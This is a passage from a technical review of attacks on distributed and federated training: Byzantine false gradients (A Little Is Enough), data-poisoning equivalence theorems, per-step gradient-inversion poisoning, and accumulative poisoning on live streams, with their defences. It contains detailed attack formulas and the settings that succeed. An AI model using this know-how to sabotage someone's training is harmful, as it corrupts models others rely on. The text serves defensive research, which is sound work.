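Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack on this weakness. The dishonest senders estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each coordinate, meaning each weight's entry in the gradient. They then all send the same vector, which differs from the mean by a small multiple of the spread in every coordinate:

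$$(g_{bad})_j = \mu_j - z\,\sigma_j$$

The attackers can add or subtract zσ. In the original experiments, machines sent updated weights instead of gradients, and the attackers added zσ. The attackers don't need to see what the honest machines send. If all the machines draw data from the same distribution, the attackers can estimate μ and σ from their own machines.

In an invented example, two of ten senders are dishonest. The honest gradients have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The attackers choose z = 1, so they send −0.5 in every coordinate. Krum scores each gradient by its squared distances to its six nearest neighbours. Two independent honest gradients have an average squared distance of 2 per coordinate. The average is also 2 between a dishonest gradient and an honest one, because the dishonest gradient's difference from the honest mean contributes 1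 and the honest gradient's variance contributes 1. But the two dishonest gradients are identical, so each has one neighbour at distance 0.

| Gradient | Distances to its six nearest neighbours | Score per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 × 2 | 12 |
| Dishonest | 1 × 0 and 5 × 2 | 10 |

With a million coordinates, chance hardly affects these totals, so Krum picks a dishonest gradient and the model moves in exactly the wrong direction. Multi-Krum with m = 8 averages both dishonest gradients with six honest ones, which gives an update of 0.25 instead of 0.5. A plain average of all ten would give 0.3, so here Multi-Krum does slightly worse than no defence.

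This doesn't contradict the original proof for Krum. With ten senders and two attackers, that proof requires the true gradient to be more than six times as long as the honest gradients' typical deviation from it. In the example, the true gradient is only half as long as that deviation. If the honest gradients varied much less, say with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same attack would only lower the update from 0.5 to 0.45 in each coordinate, even if Krum picked a false gradient every time.

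The size of z depends on the defence. Some aggregators take the median of each coordinate, or average the values closest to it. Baruch and colleagues work through a case with 50 senders, 24 of them dishonest. To control the median, the attackers need two honest values to be higher than their own. In a normal distribution, about 4% of values, or two in 50, lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the attackers can use z = 1.75.

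Baruch and colleagues split the training data among 51 machines. They first measured the harm a shift could do if every machine applied it and the server averaged the results. A small network on MNIST fell from 96.1% accuracy to 82.4% at z = 1 and 77.8% at z = 1.5. On CIFAR-10, a seven-layer network fell from 59.6% to 20.9% and 17.5% at the same settings. Baruch and colleagues attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to the difficulty of the task, because gradients vary more between machines on harder data, which lets the attacker shift them further.

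They then tested several aggregators on CIFAR-10, with z = 1 and the attacker controlling about 20% of the machines. Trimmed mean averages the values nearest the median in each coordinate. Bulyan uses Krum to select candidates, then applies a trimmed mean to them. The last column is calculated from the reported relative drops.

| Aggregator | Relative drop in accuracy | Approximate accuracy left |
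|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Krum's 20% accuracy is close to the result when every machine was dishonest, as we would expect if Krum chose a dishonest vector in almost every round. Even when only 5% of the machines were dishonest, accuracy under Krum fell by a third. The plain average did best because the honest majority diluted the shift. But a server can't rely on averaging, because an attacker who knows the server uses it can switch to the trick that controls an average completely.

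None of these models fell to chance level. The network was also weak before the attack, and a drop from 60% to 20% on a small 2019 model is only a rough guide to how a modern one would fare. An attacker has complete control over a plain average. Against robust aggregators, attacks in these tests did severe but incomplete damage.

### When bad data can match false gradients

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in one kind of shared training, an attacker can do as much harm with data as with false gradients. The setting is personalised federated learning. Each of N users has a dataset D_n and a local model θ_n, and all of them share a global model ρ. Training minimises

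$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda\sum_{n=1}^{N} \|\rho-\theta_n\|^2$$

The first sum makes each local model fit its user's data, and the second pulls the local models and the global one together. As λ grows, this approaches ordinary federated learning with one model for everyone.

According to the theorem, a gradient attack that converges can bring the global model ρ to an attacker's target θ† if and only if, for any margin of error, some dataset makes ρ end within that margin of θ†. The proof requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and a property that Farhadkhani and colleagues call local PAC* learning, which they prove for linear and logistic regression. The property is that any user who supplies enough honest data gets a local model as close as they like to the one that generated the data, whatever the other users do.

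With the squared penalty above, an attacker can build the data in three steps.

1. **Find the gradient.** The attacker works out what the other users sent in the previous round from how the global model moved, assumes they will send the same again, and submits whatever would bring ρ to θ†. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this the counter-gradient attack. It is the trick for controlling an average, but with an estimate in place of the other users' actual gradients. They prove that ρ converges to θ† if the learning rate is small enough, and that the attacker's gradient settles at some g_∞.
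2. **Turn the gradient into a local model.** An honest user with local model θ_s would send 2λ(ρ − θ_s). At ρ = θ†, this equals g_∞ if θ_s = θ† − g_∞/(2λ). The attacker can therefore fix that local model and follow the protocol honestly from then on.
3. **Turn the local model into data.** The attacker labels many inputs with the local model from step 2. Because of the local PAC* property, training on enough of these examples recovers that model.

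With the squared penalty, the best global model is the average of all the local ones. Suppose each model is one number, and ten honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 0. To bring the average of all eleven models to 1, the attacker needs a local model of 11. The attacker has to multiply the target value by the number of users, as with a false gradient.

Labelling random inputs can take a lot of data, so Farhadkhani and colleagues chose inputs near the decision boundaries of the attacker's model, where it gives different labels equal probability, because those inputs are the most informative about where the boundaries are. For linear regression, a single example is enough, though its size grows with the number of users and simple outlier checks could catch it.

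An experiment tested the attack on MNIST with a linear classifier and ten honest users, who had 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the global model to label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, which would reduce its accuracy to zero. With 2,000 poisoned examples, a poisoning ratio of 3.3%, the global model learned the attacker's labels.

Gradient Canceling lowered logistic regression's accuracy on MNIST by only 23 points with almost the same ratio. The personalised setting probably explains much of the gap. The attacker's 2,000 examples form a separate dataset with no clean images, so they only have to determine the attacker's own local model. That model counts as one of eleven in the global average, however few examples produced it. The 3.3% ratio therefore understates the attacker's influence. The 2,000 images also contained pixel values that no image file could hold. A version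 of the attack restricted to valid values worked equally well but needed far more data.

The theorem proves that the two attacks are equally powerful, but both could be weak. When Farhadkhani and colleagues replaced the squared distance in the penalty with the unsquared distance, no user could send a gradient longer than λ, and the counter-gradient attack failed on MNIST.

They also used the equivalence to show that known limits on defences apply to data poisoning. No algorithm in this setting can protect the global model once half the users are dishonest. With F dishonest users out of N, the worst-case error can be as large as F/(N − F) times the largest difference between two honest users' preferred models. If 20 users out of 100 are dishonest, the error can be as large as a quarter of that difference.

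### Why the theorem leaves deep networks open

Farhadkhani and colleagues ran a similar attack on CIFAR-10 using VGG-13, a pre-trained convolutional network, but trained only its last layer. This amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, so the loss is convex and the theorem applies.

The theorem no longer applies once a second layer can change. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If the correct output equals the input, a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both fit perfectly. Halfway between them, at a = b = 0, the network always outputs zero and the loss is higher, which can't happen with a convex loss.

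This breaks the attack's third step. The labels can determine which function the attacker's local model computes but not which weights it uses, and the global model depends on the weights. In a large network, swapping two neurons along with their connections also leaves every output unchanged, so the data can't identify a single "preferred model". Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest one could restate their definition in terms of functions instead of weights, but they don't prove a theorem of that kind.

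Even in the last-layer experiment, the attacker submitted lists of features rather than images, which Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge "does not quite correspond to data poisoning". To poison images, an attacker must also find real images that produce the chosen features, and this requirement greatly weakened Gradient Canceling when Lu, Yang and colleagues attacked pre-trained networks. Whether data could match false gradients in a fully trained deep network remained open until Bouaziz and colleagues tried turning false gradients into images at every training step.

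### When defences against false gradients help against bad data

An image can change the weights only through the gradient it produces, so an aggregator that limits the harm from any gradient a machine might send also limits the harm from any data that machine might hold. Such a defence may be overcautious, because it also guards against gradients that no image could produce, and this may reduce accuracy.

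Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) answer this objection for the worst case in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*. They prove that, even when the attacker can only corrupt the data on some machines, a defence designed specifically for bad data would not give a substantially better worst-case guarantee than defences designed for arbitrary gradients. The analysis assumes smooth losses and a limit on how much the honest machines' data differ, and it covers attackers who want to do general harm, not those with a particular target.

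They also compare two ways of spreading the poison. The attacker can corrupt all the data on some machines and a fraction of the data on each of the others. The defences are optimal against both, but fully poisoned machines do more harm when the machines hold different kinds of data. This makes sense, because a server that receives an unusual gradient can't easily tell whether the machine's data is poisoned or just unusual. If a machine has only a few bad examples, its good ones still contribute to its gradient.

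A defence with an optimal worst-case guarantee can still do worse than plain averaging against some attacks. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who can change only the labels on some machines. They prove that the plain average beats the leading robust aggregators when the machines' data differ enough, and their experiments support this. For example, if one hospital in a network treats a rare disease, a robust aggregator may discard its gradient as an outlier, which would do more damage than including a few wrong labels from other hospitals in the average. A developer who expects wrong labels but trusts the machines to compute their gradients correctly may be better off with the plain average than with Multi-Krum.

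False gradients may also do more harm than bad data to a model's performance on new data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) found this in *Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms*. Earlier theory gave similar guarantees for both threats, but those guarantees concern how well the model fits the honest training data. A server could require each machine to prove cryptographically that its gradient came from data it had committed to in advance. This would prevent false gradients, but an attacker could still commit to poisoned data.

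## Experiments that make new poisoned examples at every training step

Bouaziz and colleagues (final version December 2025) tested whether poisoned images can have the same effect on a deep network as false gradients. They gave the data poisoner the access a gradient attacker usually has, so it could see the current weights and act again at every training step. With plain SGD, three out of four training runs of a small image classifier broke down when poisoned images made up 1% of each batch. With Adam, the same network lost less than one point of accuracy.

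### What the attacker knows and does

The attacker knows the model's current weights, the optimiser, the aggregator and the way the learner draws its batches. The attacker can't see the clean batch that the learner is about to use, but has an auxiliary dataset from the same distribution and uses it to estimate what that batch's gradient will be. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The attacker draws a batch from the auxiliary dataset and computes each image's gradient at the current weights.
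2. From these, the attacker works out a false gradient that would harm the model.
3. The attacker makes images whose own average gradient is as close as possible to the false one.
4. The learner adds these images to the clean batch, computes all the gradients and updates the weights.

The poisoned images make up a share α of the mixed batch. Bouaziz and colleagues tried values from 1% to 48%. In their main experiments, every poisoned example had to be a 32-by-32-pixel colour image with values from 0 to 255, paired with one of the ten class labels. The image didn't have to show anything recognisable or match its label.

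They also tested a second attacker, who skips step 3 and submits the false gradient directly. They expected this attacker to set the upper limit on the damage.

### Turning a gradient into an image

Step 3 uses gradient inversion, a technique from privacy research. People share gradients instead of data partly to protect privacy, but *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone who sees a gradient can often reconstruct the picture it was computed from in high resolution.

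*Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022) describes the procedure. The snooper starts with a dummy image, computes the gradient it would produce, and compares that with the shared gradient. The snooper then adjusts the pixels to bring the two closer and repeats. In the version by Geiping and colleagues, the snooper solves

$$\min_{x}\; 1-\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x),y),\; g\big) + \lambda\, TV(x)$$

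Here g is the shared gradient and x is the dummy image. The cosine ignores the lengths of the two gradients and is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. TV(x), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the search favours smooth pictures over noise.

*Witches' Brew* had already used a similar method for targeted poisoning. The attacker uses gradient matching to choose almost imperceptible changes to a small part of the training set, so that a newly trained model misclassifies one particular test image.

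A snooper knows that the search has a solution, because a real picture produced the gradient, but there may be no image that produces a poisoner's false gradient. A gradient has one number for each weight in the network. The network that Bouaziz and colleagues attacked has 1.6 million weights, about 520 for each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture, so the poisoner has far fewer numbers to adjust than to match.

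A single image cannot produce every possible gradient in a fully connected layer. In the gradient from one image, each weight's entry is the input to that weight times the error signal at the neuron it feeds. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons, and the attacker wants an entry of 1 for the weight from the first input to the first neuron, 1 for the weight from the second input to the second neuron, and 0 for the other two. The two 1s require both inputs and both error signals to be nonzero, but then all four entries are nonzero, so no single image can produce this gradient. Two images might produce it together, one for each 1, so an attacker with several images per batch can produce a wider range of gradients.

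Exact gradient matches are hard to find even when the target gradient comes from real data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* studies model owners who want to pretend that they trained on a different dataset, which requires finding different batches that give almost the same gradients. Current methods don't match the gradients closely enough, so a verifier can easily detect the fraud. A poisoner can use a much rougher match, because a gradient that only resembles the target may still do harm.

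### Three false gradients to imitate

Bouaziz and colleagues adapted three gradient attacks. Write g_aux for the average gradient of the auxiliary batch, g_p for that of the poisoned images, and g_mix for the average of both, weighted by their shares of the batch. The attacker minimises one of these:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Gradient ascent:}\quad & \cos(g_{mix},\, g_{aux})\\
\text{Orthogonal gradient:}\quad & \cos(g_{mix},\, g_{aux})^2\\
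\text{A Little Is Enough:}\quad & \|g_p-(g_{aux}-z\sigma)\|^2
\end{aligned}$$

The first is meant to reverse the update, so that SGD increases the loss. The second is meant to stall training by making the update perpendicular to the useful direction. The third imitates the attack by Baruch and colleagues, which shifts each entry of the gradient by z times its standard deviation. The attacker picks the z that moves the aggregator's output furthest.

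Multi-Krum limits the choice of z because it discards gradients that are too far from the others. With a plain average, the shift grows in proportion to z, so there is no best value and any search for one has to stop at an arbitrary point. A Little Is Enough then requires a very long gradient. Standard deviations are never negative, so subtracting zσ lowers every entry of the gradient, which makes SGD move the corresponding weight up. An attacker who could match a large enough target at every step would therefore push all the weights up, regardless of the clean data.

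Gradient ascent is a poor guide for the attacker when there is little poison. If the poisoned images' gradient points directly opposite the clean gradient but is too weak to overcome it, the mixed gradient gets shorter but keeps its direction. The cosine stays at 1, so a search that uses only the cosine has no measure of progress. At α = 1%, the poisoned gradient must be more than 99 times as long as the clean gradient to overcome it. This may be one reason the third attack worked better in the experiments with SGD.

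### A first test on XOR

Before turning to photographs, Bouaziz and colleagues tried a toy problem with two inputs between 0 and 1. The correct label is 1 if exactly one input is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This is the XOR function, which no linear classifier can learn. They trained a small fully connected network on 1,000 points, using all of them at every step.

They then laid a grid of candidate poisons over the input space and gave each the wrong label. For each candidate, they added enough copies to reach a chosen α, took one training step, and measured accuracy. With two inputs, an attacker can try every point on the grid, so this needed no gradient inversion.

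With α = 10%, or about 111 copies of the worst point, one training step reduced the network's accuracy to nearly that of random guessing. With α = 0.5%, or about five copies, one step was not enough, but Bouaziz and colleagues report that several were enough.

The experiment shows that a single update on valid data can ruin a trained nonlinear network. But it is weak evidence of how much poison an image classifier can withstand, because the XOR network only has to identify which of four squares a point lies in, and a small shift in its boundaries can change its predictions for whole squares at once.

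### Three of four runs diverged under SGD

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, split into training, validation and auxiliary sets. The network had two convolutional and three fully connected layers and was trained for 50 epochs. Bouaziz and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best without poison. They ran every setting four times, each time with new starting weights, new starting poison and a new data split. Without an attack, the network's best validation accuracy was about 67%, so it is a much weaker classifier than the ResNet-18 used in most of the one-time experiments, which reaches 95%.

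With plain SGD, an ordinary average and α = 1%, the ascent and orthogonal attacks at most slowed training slightly. A Little Is Enough made three of the four runs diverge, meaning that the weights grew out of control. Every poisoned image in those runs was valid. Larger shares of poison made accuracy rise more slowly or collapse sooner.

The claim of random-level accuracy with 1% poison therefore rests on three of four runs of one small network; the fourth did not diverge. Four runs are too few to estimate reliably how often the attack would succeed, since the exact 95% confidence interval for three successes in four is about 19% to 99%. Even so, the damage is far greater than anyone had achieved with a small share of one-time poison. Gradient Canceling, for example, left a ResNet-18 with 81% accuracy at ε = 3%.

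The reachability thresholds of Lu and colleagues don't rule out divergence, since they assume that training settles.

But divergence may be easier to prevent than other kinds of failure. The learner's best learning rate can be close to the rate at which training becomes unstable even without an attacker, and a somewhat lower rate might prevent divergence on the same poison. The attacked network also has no normalisation layers, which most modern image classifiers use to keep their internal values within a moderate range. Many developers also clip gradients, shortening any that exceed a set length. If the learner clipped each example's gradient separately, an image that makes up 1% of the batch could no longer have 99 times the usual influence on the update. None of the learners in these experiments clipped gradients in this way, so the result shows what can happen to plain SGD without the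 usual safeguards.

### What a learner could still save

The network may have been usable before it collapsed. Bouaziz and colleagues note that early stopping limits the effects of the poisoned images, though the quality of the saved weights depends on how long the attacker took to succeed.

Early stopping is only a partial remedy, and it needs clean validation images, which the learners in these experiments had. In their main comparison, Bouaziz and colleagues scored the best weights from each run, and they still describe the damage at α = 1% as "significant". The stronger description, "random-level", fits the final state of the runs that diverged.

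When the attacker sent false gradients directly and training used SGD with a plain average, the best validation accuracy in the whole run was about 10%, or chance level, for all three attacks at every α from 1% up. The network never learned anything, so there was no useful checkpoint to go back to. The victim of poisoned images may only have to go back to an earlier checkpoint, which is a large practical difference even where both kinds of attack end at chance level.

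### Adam slowed down but did not break

None of the attacks with poisoned images made the same convolutional network useless when the learner used Adam. The table gives the network's best validation accuracy, in per cent, and the epoch in which it reached it.

| Share of poison in each batch | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal gradient | A Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 (epoch 4) | 67.1 (epoch 4) | 67.1 (epoch 4) |
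| 1% | 66.4 (5) | 66.4 (5) | 66.3 (6) |
| 5% | 66.5 (7) | 65.3 (7) | 66.3 (7) |
| 10% | 63.6 (19) | 63.9 (14) | 65.7 (10) |
| 20% | 61.2 (34) | 62.5 (17) | 62.1 (22) |

Even when a fifth of every batch was poison, the network lost at most 6 points of its 57-point advantage over guessing. The attack that had broken three runs under SGD lowered the network's accuracy by 0.8 points at the same α.

Bouaziz and colleagues explain that Adam normalises the gradient, so training can't diverge as abruptly. That is true, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Adam did not stop the attacker who supplied false gradients directly instead of images. Under that attack, accuracy with Adam never rose above about 10%, even at α = 1%.

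| Learner using Adam | Direct false gradients | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough, α = 1% | 10.2% | 66.3% |
| A Little Is Enough, α = 20% | 10.2% | 62.1% |
| Gradient ascent, α = 20% | 10.0% | 61.2% |

The difference is probably that a direct attacker can send an overwhelming gradient at every step, while a poisoned image can produce one only sometimes. When every step has an overwhelming gradient, both of Adam's running averages consist almost entirely of the attacker's values. Dividing one by the other then shrinks the step, but the attacker still controls its direction. Occasional overwhelming gradients may be enough under SGD, since one enormous step can ruin the weights, but under Adam each one mostly enlarges the divisor and shortens the steps that follow. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a record of how closely the poisoned images matched their targets at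 each step would do much to settle it.

With 20% poison, gradient ascent did delay the network's best epoch, from 4 to 34. Bouaziz and colleagues treat slowing training as a goal in itself, because training a large model is expensive. But the later peak doesn't show that the network took over eight times as long to become useful. A network that peaks in its fourth epoch and doesn't improve in the next 46 is probably memorising its training images by that peak, and poison that interferes with memorising would also delay it. The time taken to reach a fixed accuracy, such as 60%, would be a better measure of the delay.

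### Getting past Multi-Krum

When the learner used SGD with Multi-Krum instead of the average, poisoned images could still succeed, but the attacker needed more of them. Bouaziz and colleagues set Multi-Krum to tolerate 10% bad gradients, but the A Little Is Enough attack drastically reduced accuracy at α = 5%.

They also counted how many poisoned images Multi-Krum let through.

| Attack | α = 1% | α = 5% | α = 10% | α = 20% |
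|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 91% |
| Orthogonal gradient | 0% | 0.03% | 18% | 85% |
| A Little Is Enough | 92% | 91% | 97% | 87% |

Up to α = 5%, Multi-Krum rejected nearly all the images from the first two attacks. At 20%, which is twice the amount of poison it was set to handle, it accepted nearly all of them. It accepted about nine in ten images from A Little Is Enough at every level. This shows that images can produce gradients that stay close to the honest ones, which is what makes the original attack hard to filter.

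An attacker's gradient may do little harm even if the defense accepts it, because a gradient close to the honest ones can shift the update only so far. Bouaziz and colleagues found that a high acceptance rate did not always mean a successful attack. Sending false gradients directly had the same limit. At α = 1%, this attack left a best accuracy of 41.7%, compared with 10.2% when the gradients were simply averaged. Reducing accuracy to 10.4% against the defense required α = 10%.

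Multi-Krum therefore helped overall, though it slightly reduced clean accuracy. It is less convenient for ordinary training than for federated learning, where the server already receives separate gradients. A learner working alone normally computes only the average gradient for the batch, and would have to compute every image's gradient separately and compare them all at each step.

### A vision transformer

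Bouaziz and colleagues repeated the experiment with a very small vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into square patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. They trained it with Adam because developers usually train transformers with Adam or a similar optimizer.

Here, poisoned images made the transformer useless under Adam when they were produced by gradient ascent or the orthogonal gradient attack, but only at high levels of contamination. A Little Is Enough, which had done the most damage to the convolutional network under SGD, only slowed the transformer's training.

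So Adam doesn't make a network immune to poisoning, and the best attack on one network may not be the best on another. It is less clear why the transformer was more fragile. Small transformers tend to be hard to train from scratch on a dataset as small as CIFAR-10, and a network that barely learns without poison may be easier to stop from learning altogether. A test on a transformer that starts from pre-trained weights, as most do in practice, would be more informative.

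### How realistic the images have to be

The attack grew weaker as the limits on the poisoned pictures became stricter. Bouaziz and colleagues compared three levels of restriction in the setting where the attack worked best, which used SGD, a plain average and A Little Is Enough. In the loosest, pixels could take any value. In the second, which was used for the main results, pixel values had to lie in the range of a real image file. In the strictest, every poisoned picture also had to be close to a real one.

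Gradient Canceling followed the same pattern on MNIST, but its most striking result disappeared when the poisoned images were restricted to valid pixels, while the most striking result here remains under that restriction. This is probably because the attacker here can respond to the current weights. A one-time attacker has to find images that will strongly affect weights that don't exist yet, and extreme pixel values are a crude way to ensure that they do.

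The strictest set is difficult to interpret. Bouaziz and colleagues limit the sum of all the changes to a picture to 32/255, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the attacker could change 32 of the picture's 3,072 values by one level each, which nobody could see. If the limit instead applied to each value separately, the attacker could change every value by 32 levels, four times the limit in most studies of unlearnable examples. An attack that works under the summed limit would be alarming, but one that needs the per-value limit would leave visible marks on every picture.

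### What the 1% counts

The 1% is a share of each batch, and the attacker makes new images every time. Bouaziz and colleagues don't say how many different images this adds up to, but it follows from their set-up. If there are N clean images, the attacker supplies N × α/(1 − α) poisoned ones per epoch, and after E epochs the number of different poisoned images for each clean one is

$$E\cdot\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

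The total number of poisoned examples does not depend on the batch size. Over 50 epochs at α = 1%, it is about half the number of clean images, and it grows quickly with α.

| Share of each batch, α | Different poisoned images per clean image after 50 epochs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51 |
| 5% | 2.6 |
| 10% | 5.6 |
| 20% | 12.5 |
| 48% | 46 |

The attacker needs fewer poisoned images if training breaks down early. If the weights diverge in the fifth epoch, the attacker has used at most 5% as many poisoned images as there are clean ones, and any added later make no difference.

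The 1% is the correct share of the learner's training that uses poisoned images, but the larger number would matter to a person who has to upload the images or a company that has to screen them. At α = 20%, the attacker would have to supply over twelve new images for every clean one.

The number of images is also only part of the attack's advantage. Each poisoned image is made for the network's weights at a single step, and those weights depend partly on all the earlier poison. To separate the two effects, one could collect every poisoned image from a run that diverged, combine them with the clean images in a fixed dataset, and train a new network on it. If the new network still learned, the attack's power would come mainly from adapting the images to the current weights. At α = 1%, at most about a third of this fixed dataset would be poison.

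The closest experiment to such a test is the one-time attack on MNIST by Li and colleagues. They also used gradient inversion, but for weights that the victim did not have, and most runs ended at 86–88% accuracy. Their images imitated gradients that real digits produce, so a matching image was certain to exist. This made the search easier, but it meant they could not choose whichever gradient would do the most harm.

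### What an attacker would need in practice

Bouaziz and colleagues call their threat model "impractical" for now and name four assumptions that further research should relax.

In these experiments, the attacker has auxiliary images from the same distribution as the victim's. An attacker with different images, or none, would estimate the clean gradient less accurately. This is probably the easiest assumption to meet, because scraping the same websites as the victim might yield similar enough images.

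**Access to the weights.** An outsider without the victim's weights would have to use a surrogate model. The surrogate's weights would differ from the victim's even if the two models gave similar answers, so an image with a harmful gradient in one may have a harmless gradient in the other.

**Visibility.** The images must be valid files but need not look like photographs of anything, so a person who checked the dataset might remove them. Earlier researchers made targeted poison that resembles ordinary pictures, but nobody has yet shown that this attack works at full strength with such images.

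**Number of interventions.** The attacker makes new poisoned examples at every training step, thousands of times in a run. Bouaziz and colleagues suggest limiting the number of times the attacker can do this, which would show how quickly the damage shrinks toward the ordinary case, where the attacker can poison the data only once.

The attack also takes a lot of computation. At every training step, the attacker has to solve a new optimisation problem. Adjusting each pixel requires working out how it changes a gradient, which takes more computation than the gradient itself. Bouaziz and colleagues mention that this kept them from trying larger models and datasets.

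A participant in federated learning most closely resembles this attacker, because the server sends out the current weights every round. But such a participant can usually send a false gradient directly, which works better and takes almost no effort. Poisoned images are the better option only when the server computes the gradients itself or checks that each one comes from real data. If the server also made participants commit to their data before training, it would stop this attack, because the attacker needs each round's weights to make the images for that round. A system that trains continuously on user uploads and publishes its weights during training would be more exposed, but the attacker would still have to get new images into nearly every batch before the weights changed.

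In an appendix, Bouaziz and colleagues argue that contamination well above a fraction of a percent is realistic, citing estimates that bots run between 5% and 15% of Twitter accounts. These estimates are some evidence about how much poison a determined group could supply, but they don't support the other assumptions, since the people who run those bots can't see a model's weights between training steps.

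A search in December 2026 found no independent replication of the attack, although Bouaziz and colleagues have published their code. Some earlier experiments on live data streams, in which the poisoner also acts repeatedly, are relevant to their claim to be first. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) is the closest follow-up and shares an author with the original paper. Its attacker still has repeated access and knows the weights, but can only change labels on existing images.

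## Experiments with live data streams, changed order and flipped labels

The attacker in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments makes new images at every training step. Other researchers have studied attackers who also interfere during training but under different restrictions, such as changing only the order of the data or only the labels. The duration of the damage matters as much as its severity, because a learner can often recover a model that fails only briefly.

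### A collapse after 1,000 quiet steps

Some services keep training on data as it arrives, and their operators may watch accuracy and stop training when it drops. An attacker who does a little damage at every step gives the operator time to react. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that avoids this early warning. The attacker first changes the weights so that the model is easier to damage, while keeping accuracy nearly level. A single "trigger batch" then ruins the model's accuracy.

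The attack relies on how one training step changes the loss on held-out data. With weights θ, learning rate β, held-out data S_val and trigger batch S_T, the change is approximately

$$-\beta\;\nabla L(S_{val};\theta)\cdot\nabla L(S_T;\theta)$$

In an ordinary model, the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so their product is positive and the loss falls. The attacker wants weights at which the product is strongly negative, so that learning from the trigger batch raises the loss on everything else:

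$$\min_{\theta,\,S_T}\;\nabla L(S_{val};\theta)\cdot\nabla L(S_T;\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(S_{val};\theta)\le L_0+\gamma$$

Here L_0 is the held-out loss without the attack, and γ is the largest rise that the attacker expects to go unnoticed. The attacker can't set the weights directly, but can steer them by altering each incoming batch S_t so that its gradient lines up with

$$\nabla L(S_t;\theta_t)+\lambda\,\nabla_\theta\big[\nabla L(S_{val};\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(S_T;\theta_t)\big]$$

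The first term is the gradient of the unaltered batch, which keeps accuracy up. The second makes the product smaller with each step, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The trigger batch appears in this formula from the first step, so the attacker must know or control a batch that may arrive 1,000 steps later, which is a strong assumption for a live stream.

Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs, ran the quiet phase for 1,000 steps (two epochs), and then fed in one clean batch. Accuracy fell from 82.09% to 27.66% in one update. Without the quiet phase, a poisoned update under the same limit on gradient length lowered accuracy only from 83% to 72%.

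However, this result comes from a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker altered gradients, not images. Pang and colleagues treated each of the 100 examples in a batch as a separate participant. They limited the length of the combined gradient but not of each participant's, so one dishonest participant could still choose the direction of the whole update. The attack did much less damage in the experiments they call online learning, where the attacker had to alter images.

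| What the attacker altered | Accuracy before the trigger batch | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the trigger batch only | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| All images in the quiet phase and the trigger batch | 78.0% | 66.0% |
| A tenth of those images | 81.4% | 75.1% |
| Gradients in the quiet phase, with a clean trigger batch | 82.1% | 27.7% |
| Gradients for 500 steps, then a poisoned trigger batch | – | 15.6% |

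When a poisoned trigger batch followed a quiet phase, accuracy fell as low as 15.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, but this result also depends on false gradients. With no limit on gradient length, the quiet phase was unnecessary, since one poisoned update reduced accuracy to 10.2%. In the experiments with altered images, the model kept at least 66% accuracy and remained useful.

In some of those experiments, the attacker could also change the settings of the victim's optimiser, which someone who only supplies images could not do. Pang and colleagues raised the optimiser's momentum, which controls how much of the previous step carries over into the next one, from 0.9 to 1.1 during the quiet phase. With a clean trigger batch, this doubled the drop from about 4 points to 8.

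Pang and colleagues calculate that only 4.76% of all the data fed to the model is poisoned, or 2 epochs out of 42. This assumes the attacker alters everything that arrives during those two epochs. The other 40 epochs lower the percentage, but they came before the attack and could not dilute the poison as it arrived. An operator who sampled the stream during the quiet phase would find every item poisoned.

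They measured accuracy immediately after the trigger batch and did not report whether it recovered. A few more epochs of training would have shown whether the damage lasted. Further training on clean data might repair much of it, since a single step caused the collapse. The operator could also restore a saved copy of the model, but a copy from late in the quiet phase would probably still be fragile.

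### Detecting the quiet phase

Tight limits on gradient length reduce the damage but also slow ordinary training. When Pang and colleagues cut the limit to a hundredth of its earlier value, the model still had 81% accuracy after the same attack. They also found that common outlier detectors were worse at detecting images from the quiet phase than ordinary poison.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, look for a different sign of tampering. They give each incoming image x to the current model and to a copy saved k epochs earlier, and measure how much the two sets of predicted probabilities differ:

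$$D\big(f(x;\theta_{t-k}),\,f(x;\theta_t)\big)$$

In CIFAR-10 experiments, outputs from the current model barely separated clean images from poisoned ones. Comparing them with the outputs of a copy from 20 epochs earlier separated the two groups much better, because the attacker made the poisoned images for the current weights and the older copy gives different outputs for them. The difference between the two models' outputs grew faster for poisoned images than for harmless but unusual ones, such as photos of house numbers.

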